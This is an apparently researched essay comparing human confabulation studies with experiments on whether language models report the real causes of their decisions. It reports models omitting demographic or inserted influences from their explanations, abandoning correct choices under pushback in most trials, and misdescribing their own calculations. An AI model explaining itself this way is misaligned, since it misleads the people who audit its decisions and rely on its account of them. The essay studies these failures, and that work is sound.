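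But many of the new flips may have had little to do with prejudice. When the researchers changed only the person's sex, the models predicted "yes" for just the man in 1,323 of the new flips and for just the woman in 1,311. Changing any word near the start of a long text may change what follows. Race had a clearer effect. The models predicted that only the non-white defendant would reoffend in 559 of the new flips, and only the white defendant in 315. The difference disadvantages the minority group, unlike the biases in hiring and lending. Most of it came from QwQ-32B, which had favoured minority applicants in the loan task.

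Some of this reasoning did mention the trait. Pan and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-32B's reasoning about a person's income included openly gendered assumptions. One example doesn't show how common this was, and the three models are older and smaller than the strongest commercial models of late 2026. How often those newer models mention a trait that changed their decision is an open question.

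Models also fail to mention influences other than demographic traits. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting text directly into models' reasoning changed their answers. When asked to explain the change, the models didn't acknowledge the inserted text in more than 90% of the cases with extreme hints.

Other recent models have discussed group membership freely. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) examines the reasoning of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and others in triage dilemmas, where they had to choose which group of people to save. The prompts contained cues that might push the choice towards one group. Demographic cues sometimes moved the choice the other way, and the models then typically wrote about fairness or discrimination. An obvious push towards one group raises the subject of discrimination,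 but a name at the top of a résumé can affect the answer without raising it.

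## What people know about the causes of their own choices

The students who removed a Black juror and cited his work as a journalist may have been hiding the influence of race, or they may have been unaware of it. The second explanation requires that people can be unaware of what influenced a decision they have just made. Psychologists have debated whether this happens for half a century, mostly by studying choices between things like stockings, photographs and rented homes, where people have little reason to hide their motives.

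### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. Introspection means reporting one's own mental processes by observing them directly, rather than inferring them from one's behaviour as an outsider would. In their best-known experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

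All four pairs of stockings had the same weave, so although a fine weave is a good reason to like a stocking, it can't explain why someone picked the pair on the right. Similarly, the debt ratio couldn't explain why only one version of the loan application succeeded.

Some shoppers may have been unwilling to agree to something that sounded silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. That explanation is less likely for their word-association experiment, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

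About half of these students would have given the same answer without the word pairs, so their explanations may have been right. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, around a third of students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports didn't match the real effects well. For some answers no student reported an influence, and for others the number who did was more than twice the number the pairs could have influenced.

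Another of their experiments comes closer to prejudice. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and who behaved either warmly or coldly. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version rated them attractive, and most who saw the cold version rated them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the man had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. This resembles Justice Marshall's example of the prosecutor who sees a Black juror as "sullen".

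### Shared theories of what causes what

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by applying theories about what usually causes what, rather than by introspection. They mostly share these theories with others in their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may never have examined his own enjoyment. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. These theories are often true, so the explanations will often be right too, but anyone else who held the same theories could have given them.

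Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five details had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

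| Rating of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and the real effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

A correlation near 0 means the two sets of numbers were unrelated. The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were largely inaccurate, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

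The agreement between readers and observers is the strongest part of this result. The low correlations are weaker evidence, because each one rests on five averages, one for each detail. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is statistically compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The averages also hide differences between individuals. If the coffee spill made some readers like the applicant less and others like the applicant more, every reader could have reported her own reaction correctly without the average report matching the average effect.

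Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the causes of their choices accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes. For example, they expected university admissions officers to know roughly how much weight they give to each kind of information in an applicant's file, because their profession has rules about it.

Race and gender are awkward cases for this theory, because most people know that employers sometimes discriminate. But people who know this don't necessarily apply it to themselves. When psychologists explained an experiment's hypothesis to its participants afterward, the participants typically found it plausible and said that many others had probably reacted that way, but that they themselves had not.

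### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Some of the most striking evidence for confabulation comes from studies of brain surgery patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. After the surgery, the left half, which usually controls speech, receives no information about pictures that appear only on the left of the patient's view. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a famous case in 1978. The left half of a patient's brain received a picture of a chicken's claw, and the right half received a picture of a snowy scene. He then chose from a set of other pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half of the brain controls. He explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

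The snow had presumably led the patient to choose the shovel, but he couldn't say so. His explanation shows that a person can give a fluent reason for an action without any access to its cause. Researchers went on to draw similar conclusions about people in general, as Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) note in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Generalizing from this patient is a large step, because surgery had cut off the information he needed.

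*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports similar explanations from healthy people. The researchers showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

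Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they reported afterwards. More time to choose helped somewhat, but swaps between very different faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. In what the researchers called choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice and then defend the one they didn't make.

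Some participants gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, such as praising a woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Many explanations were too general to show which photograph they applied to. On average, people defending a swapped choice sounded as confident and gave as much detail as people explaining a real one.

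Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are often confabulated too, since they sound so much like the ones people give for choices they didn't make. But accurate and mistaken explanations can sound alike, so the similarity doesn't establish this. The experiment gives people false evidence of what they chose and then asks them to explain it, which rarely happens in ordinary life. It shows that people can give convincing reasons without knowing a cause, but not how often they do so when explaining choices they actually made.

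### Reversed moral and political opinions

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) examined moral views, which people might be expected to know better than their taste in faces. The researchers asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One was that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had firmly opposed surveillance now seemed to support it.

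When the researchers asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People with stronger views were more likely to notice, but even when their original answers were at the very ends of the scale, they missed about a third of the reversals. Hall and colleagues point out that this is a problem for theories that trace moral judgments to gut feelings, because the reversed statement ought to have felt wrong.

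The procedure may have made it harder to object, because after each participant read out a reversed statement, the experimenter repeated the false opinion back as a question ("so you do agree that...?"). But participants could easily have said that they had misread the statement or ticked the wrong end of the scale, and those who noticed a reversal usually did say something like that.

Rieznik and colleagues ran a similar experiment just before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In the online version, they altered 4,848 answers about political issues and asked participants whether they wanted to change them. Participants left 55% of the altered answers as they were. Each alteration moved the answer only a little past the middle of the scale, so some people may have noticed the change and not minded.

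At the end, the researchers told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. About 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a group whose answers the researchers hadn't altered, a difference that could be due to chance. People may accept a false record of one opinion without changing related commitments, such as how they intend to vote.

### Swaps that people notice but don't report

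Detection rates vary too much between studies for choice blindness to be a fixed limit of the mind. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 swaps. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of altered questionnaire answers, although 72% of participants missed at least one.

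The answer also depends on when researchers ask. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out about 10% of the swaps at the time, but the detection rate was between 55% and 58% when they were asked afterwards. Some may have been too polite or too shy to contradict an adult at the time, and others may have claimed to have noticed because they were embarrassed to have missed the swap.

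In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people detect swaps they don't report. They had 64 people choose between pictures on a computer and measured their pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. Participants' pupils widened more on swapped trials, whether or not they reported the swap. Participants also admitted afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect a swap but are reluctant to say so.

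If that is right, many of the explanations in these experiments were not confabulations. Someone who knows that the photograph is wrong and praises it anyway is being polite or playing along, which is closer to lying. But a wider pupil shows only that the person responded to the swap in some way, which could happen without conscious recognition. Unlike the original experiment, this one also used no card trick and gave people five seconds to look at each picture before they had to explain anything. The evidence is thinnest for the most important cases, the swaps that people neither reported at the time nor identified later. In the first part of the experiment, only 11 participants provided pupil data for these swaps.

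Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed that people missed the swaps and weren't just afraid to say something was odd. In Rieznik and colleagues' study, participants were less confident in the altered answers even when they didn't correct them, so they seem to have registered that something was wrong without acting on it. Probably some people in these experiments were fooled and others kept quiet, in proportions that depend on the trick and the setting.

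### The critics' case

In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't report. They said this made the claim hard to refute, because anything a person reports correctly can be reclassified as something other than a process. They also argued that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the study of the crisis-centre applicant, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. They suggested that psychologists should ask under what conditions people have such access, instead of whether they have it at all.

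In the 1980s, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on whatever they are attending to, especially if they think aloud while doing a task. Errors arise when a researcher asks for reasons later, because people then have to reconstruct what happened or fill the gaps with theories. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson erred by asking people to explain their choices, and by asking afterwards. Thinking aloud is the nearest human equivalent to a model's chain of thought. But it can reveal only what a person attends to, so a shopper who never thought about position wouldn't have mentioned it while thinking aloud either.

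In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised the stockings experiment itself, arguing that position may not have directly caused the choice. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar. If shoppers chose this way, position mattered only because it determined which pair they saw last, and a shopper who denied that position influenced her was reasonably describing the comparison she had made. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics fault introspection for missing the causes of a decision process, when introspection is properly about the process itself.

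This defends introspection well, but it is less reassuring about discrimination. The shopper may describe her comparison perfectly and still be wrong about what would have changed her choice, since she would probably have picked a different pair if someone had rearranged the table. An employer who says that one candidate seemed stronger may also be describing his thoughts accurately, but we can't learn from his report whether the candidate would have seemed as strong under another name.

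Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. By then, the dispute was more about which influences on their choices people know than about whether they ever know why they chose something.

### Reports that match people's choices

The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Of the 1,144 people in its five studies, 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 decisions between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic.

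The researchers then worked out how much each attribute had influenced each person's choices. In the standard model, a person scores an option by multiplying the value of each attribute, *x*, by the weight that he or she gives it, *w*, and adding up the results:

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9$$

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality a weight of 0.2 and everything else 0. A very large home (1) with a poor kitchen (0.1) scores 0.77, and a medium-sized home (0.5) with an excellent kitchen (1) scores 0.575, so this person should choose the large one. Given 100 of the person's choices, a computer can find the weights that best fit those choices.

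Many people take shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute or counting how many attributes favour each option. Morris and colleagues allowed for these shortcuts and found that only 40% of people used the full method. Earlier studies of self-knowledge had assumed everyone did, so they may have marked people as wrong about weights they had described correctly.

After choosing, participants reported the weights they thought they had used. The researchers calculated the correlation between each person's nine reported weights and nine fitted weights, then averaged the correlations across participants.

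| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' mean correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who correctly identified their method (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

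The second row matters because about half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to remember and report. Leaving these people out reduced the correlations only slightly. People's knowledge of which attributes they had ignored doesn't explain the result either, since they also reported the relative weights of their three most important attributes fairly well.

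Comparing participants with observers is the test that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out the weights and method behind them, with a bonus for accuracy. The participants were more accurate, even though they received no such bonus. So they weren't relying only on shared theories or on what anyone could infer from their choices.

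Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the most likely explanation for participants' accuracy, though they don't claim to have proved it. Participants might still have relied on private knowledge of themselves, such as memories of hating a small flat. But people with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate, and observers of a similar age and background to the person they were judging did no better than other observers.

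They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average the experts expected a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average. The experts were much better at predicting how many people would correctly identify their own method, guessing 36% on average.

Individuals' accuracy about the causes of their own choices ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including how insightful people considered themselves. That fits Uhlmann and Cohen's finding that the people who felt most objective about choosing a police chief tended to be the most biased.

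The task made self-knowledge easier in some ways. The researchers listed every attribute in a table, made people wait seven seconds before each choice and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing. Employers who skim a pile of applications have none of this help, and may be less aware of what they are responding to.

### How both sets of findings can be true

The two sides mostly studied different influences. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes of homes that people could see, were deliberately comparing, and considered good reasons for their choice. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences they expected people to overlook, such as the word pairs, and discovered the effect of the stockings' position by accident. So people may report accurately on what they deliberately weigh but poorly on influences they neither notice nor think relevant.

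Someone could accurately report some influences on a decision and miss others. In the homes task, participants reported only on the nine listed attributes and on their method. A person who also tended to favour whichever home appeared on the right could have scored nearly perfectly without mentioning that tendency. An employer might likewise be right about how much he values experience and education, but leave out the influence of the applicant's race.

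People can also know how much weight they gave something without knowing why. In Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment, participants rated education as more important for a police chief when Michael had it. If they then relied heavily on education, they reported their priorities correctly. They apparently did not notice that Michael's gender had helped to set those priorities.

Race and gender don't clearly belong on either side of this division. A name at the top of an application is easy to see, unlike the influence of a word pair, and most people have heard that it can matter. But they also believe that it shouldn't, which gives them a reason not to look for its influence or not to admit it. Morris and colleagues did not test race or gender. They leave social biases to future research and warn that people may prefer not to know about them or not to reveal them. The jury experiment by Sommers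 and Norton varied race, but each participant made only one choice, so it couldn't measure how much race had influenced any particular person.

Their method could be adapted to do that. Participants would make 100 choices between job candidates, each presented with a first name and a list of qualifications, and then report how much the qualifications and the candidate's gender had mattered. If they reported the influence of gender more accurately than paid observers, that would be good evidence of introspection. If the observers did better, the participants were either unaware of the influence or hiding it, and paying the participants for accuracy too would help to show which.

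The researchers would also need to check whether the weights changed with the candidate's sex. Suppose someone gives education a weight of 0.6 when the man has more of it and 0.3 when the woman does, and the two cases are equally common. If that person reported a weight of 0.45, the answer would match the average and look like excellent self-knowledge, even though education had counted twice as much in a man's favour as in a woman's.

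## Self-report experiments on language models

Psychologists have to estimate a person's preferences from past choices before they can judge whether the person describes them correctly. Researchers who study language models can instead train a preference into a model and then ask the model about it. They also control exactly what text the model has available when it answers.

### Preferences that researchers trained into models

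In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as a condo's size or ceiling height. They trained the models on 50 of each character's choices but never showed them the weights.

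The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best fitted their choices between new options correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the original random weights. The researchers then asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows the correlation between these reports and the weights that fitted the trained models' choices.

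| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Models without this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the characters' preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the practice, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters, and then tested them on the other half.

Guessing from general knowledge can't explain these results. A model that guessed this way would say that Macbeth wants a large condo with high ceilings, but his weights were random and just as likely to favour a small one with low ceilings. As the first row of the table shows, models without the training did little or no better than chance. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their earlier choices, because they made each choice and each report in a separate conversation and didn't write down a choice before reporting. People in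 the study by Morris and colleagues, by contrast, could remember some of the 100 choices they had just made.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the higher figure is close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The 0.75 and 0.80 aren't strictly comparable, because the models had practised with correct answers and the people hadn't. The human figure is also an average of each person's correlation, whereas the model figure is a single correlation across all the characters.

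The practice also helped with preferences that nobody had trained into the models. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their own ideas about, say, which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Guessing is harder to rule out here, because a model that chooses Valjean's cereal by common sense can also use common sense to describe the choice, and so could any other model. Biases in hiring and lending are more like these existing preferences than like Macbeth's random ones, so this result is more relevant to them, although it is less convincing.

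### Whether the preference causes the report

A report can be accurate without depending on the thing it describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* gives the example of someone who has read a popular book about mental shortcuts and correctly guesses that she is using one, without noticing it in her own mind. Similarly, training on Macbeth's choices might teach a model to pick small condos and, separately, to say that Macbeth likes small condos. If something later changed its choices, the model might keep giving the old description. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim that their models were introspecting.

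Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a connection by repeating the experiment on open models, whose internal calculations they could examine. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report its preferences accurately, and it did so late. Early in training, the correlation between its choices and the intended preference weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers trained it only on choices throughout, so a model can evidently follow a preference consistently long before it can describe it.

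A model calculates each token in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training one layer at a time and found that the accurate version of the model depended on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate version. They suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if the information is available early enough for later layers to use. An experiment on a smaller model supports this. It reported its preferences badly when training could change all 40 of its layers, but markedly better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

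They then compared 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter that had learned the same character's preferences. For each model, they measured how much each part of what it had learned contributed to its choices and to its reports. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. This suggests that accurate reports partly share a cause with the choices. But even the accurate reporters seem to have used largely different parts of what they had learned for the two tasks.

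Researchers can also change a model's internal state without training it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as oceans, to Claude's calculations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

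Naming the injected concept is weak evidence of introspection, because a pattern associated with oceans makes a model more likely to mention oceans anyway. Reporting that there was an injection is better evidence, since oceans have nothing to do with injections. But a reader of the essay on causal bypassing objected that the model might say "yes" just because it leads into talking about the sea. Lindsey then changed the question so that Claude could name a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, and got similar results. This makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection.

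### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the choice-blindness experiment to picking the better of two chatbot answers, a task that matters for post-training. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs. For four of them, the next page showed the answer the person had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it, and asked them to explain why.

Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. After choosing an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one person praised the answer they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. As in the earlier studies of people, not everyone who stayed silent had been fooled. Nine of the 39 who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

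Wu then gave fifteen language models the same kind of task. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons. If it had chosen Response B, Wu replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made A stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials.

These models seem far more alert than the human participants, but their test was easier. The conversation still contained both responses, the model's choice and its reasons, while people saw only the wrong answer. Anyone reading the transcript could have spotted the mistake, so the models didn't need any knowledge of their own workings to do it.

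To see how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu had them give only the letter of their choice at first. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false statement significantly more often, with the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. When a model has written only "B", just that letter contradicts the claim that it preferred A, and the model has no paragraph in favour of B to continue. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, but Wu's procedure removed that reasoning from the conversation. Six models still caught nearly every false statement, perhaps because they went back to the original responses.

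Wu concludes that some models detect the mistake by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves. That seems right, but it may not fully explain DeepSeek-R1's failures. The letter it had chosen was still in the conversation, so it could have noticed the contradiction. It may have gone along with the request to defend A, much as a polite participant praises the wrong photograph. We can't tell from a model's answer alone whether it missed the mistake or went along with it.

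In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but told it that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. This is a different failure from choice blindness, because there was no false record to detect. Models that almost always corrected a false statement about their choice still abandoned that choice when someone disagreed with it, even though Wu had given them no new reason to change their minds. An auditor who tells a model that it was surely influenced by an applicant's religion should therefore be wary if it agrees.

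Models were also more likely to accept a false statement when their original preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the verdict of earlier human annotators, which isn't quite the same as being unsure. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a similar finding about people. In a 2021 experiment, misleading feedback influenced people's reports of their choices more when the evidence from their own brain activity was weak. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that people combine inner evidence with outside information, instead of either reading off a decision or inventing an explanation from nothing.

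### Using explanations to predict decisions

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models and 7,000 pairs in which the two cases differed in one or two details. Most of the cases came from real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs, and some were moral dilemmas.

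For each pair, another model saw the first case and the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer to the second case. It then made the prediction again after reading the tested model's explanation of its first answer. Mayne and colleagues call their measure of the improvement normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

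The top of the fraction is the improvement in accuracy, and the bottom is the largest improvement possible. A value of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{0.8205-0.7250}{1-0.7250}=\frac{0.0955}{0.2750}\approx 0.347$$

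In 1,000 predictions, the number of errors would fall from 275 to about 180, a reduction of 35%.

Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Luo and colleagues, using Turpin's questions about people, had found that errors fell by only 1 to 10%. The subject of the questions may account for much of the difference. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the average gain was 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

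Part of the gain may have little to do with how the models decided. Without an explanation, the predicting models too often predicted that the answer would change. Explanations reduced these errors by roughly a third to a half, possibly just by making the original answer sound firm.

Mayne and colleagues therefore ran a version of the observer test that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the top three models in each family.

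| Model family | Model's own explanation | Outside model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were more useful than an outside model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. But the outside explanations provided about 88 to 95% of the benefit. Apparently, most of what a model conveys when it explains a diagnosis is what any capable model would say about why someone might reach it. Readers and observers had similarly agreed about the crisis-centre applicant.

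The remaining advantage suggests some self-knowledge, though it could have other causes. Many of the models write private reasoning before they answer, which an outside model doesn't see. The Gemma 3 models don't, but their own explanations still had a small advantage. A model might also mention cholesterol because it generally treats cholesterol as important. Its explanation would then be a good guide to its other diagnoses even if it had no access to how it reached this one.

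Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Plunkett and colleagues describe an experiment by Felix Binder and others in which models learned to predict their own answers better than other models could. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

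### Misleading explanations and hidden bias

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predicting models got the second case wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on which model gave the explanation. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the strongest were mostly around 7%. Some of these cases may reflect inconsistent answers rather than bad explanations, because nobody can reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question.

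When models predicted people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were about 1.5 times as common if the two people in a pair had different levels of education, and about 1.3 times as common if their occupations differed. A difference in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations come mostly from models' difficulty in describing how they use complicated but relevant information, rather than from an attempt to conceal social bias.

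This is good news, but their test could easily miss the biases found in hiring and lending. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority religions changed its approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, so an explanation that never mentioned religion would still be a good guide to nearly all of its decisions and could score well. The income task may also have given models less reason to leave sex out of their explanations, because they were predicting earnings from 1994 census data, not deciding whom to hire. In at least one of the moral dilemmas, swapping the genders did expose a misleading explanation.

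### Explanations learned from people

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example of a model misdescribing its own calculation. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two processes running in parallel inside the model. One estimated the total, while the other worked out the last digit exactly. But when they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

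Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own method for adding numbers internally. Learning to predict text doesn't require the explanation to match the method. Claude's explanation fits Nisbett and Wilson's idea of shared theories, except that the theory describes how many people add, not how Claude does. This is only one example, and Anthropic's technique captures only a fraction of the model's calculations, but the evidence is unusually direct because the researchers could compare the explanation with the process itself.

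Imitation can also produce claims that couldn't be true of any language model. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times while revising it.

Comșa and Shanahan contrast this with a case where Gemini correctly judged that its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are, was low. Gemini reasoned that its recent answers had been consistent and unsurprising. They count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting really did affect the text that led to the judgment. On a stricter definition, it is closer to observing one's own behaviour, since anyone who read the same answers could have drawn the same conclusion.

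A model can also give a perceptive account of a mistake it keeps making. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three students' handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its author's age and gender. Lee picked these answers because they defied stereotypes. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one, and the 45-year-old had joked about hockey tickets. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly when it had no information about where the answers came from. DeepSeek V4 matched 23% correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, although its average stated confidence was 88%.

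Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the models to explain their original choices. DeepSeek V4 used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. In the passages Lee read, it criticised its own reasoning, for example for assuming that a sports fan must be young. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models. This shows that a model can describe an error well without being good at avoiding it. The experiment didn't test whether DeepSeek V4 could learn from its explanations, because each session started afresh.

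An accurate model has fewer mistakes to explain, which partly accounts for the differences in how often models mentioned stereotypes. But Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o also did no better than chance, about as poorly as DeepSeek V4, and they mentioned stereotypes in only 5 of 113 and 2 of 114 explanations. DeepSeek V4's self-criticism may therefore have been mostly a habit of style. The study used only three texts and no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better at the matching.

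Nisbett and Wilson's participants typically denied that they themselves had been influenced, but DeepSeek V4 readily attributed its errors to its own stereotyping once it had the right answers. Anyone who saw its guesses next to the true ages could have offered the same diagnosis, so its answer doesn't show better self-knowledge.

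## Reasons given for moral verdicts by people and by models

An employer who rejects an applicant can point to a fact about them, such as a lack of experience. Someone who calls an act wrong often appeals instead to a general principle, for example that nobody may kill an innocent person. Such a principle is a neutral reason and should hold whoever the victim is. But people may apply it to one victim and drop it for another, much as participants in the hiring experiments changed their criteria to suit the candidate.

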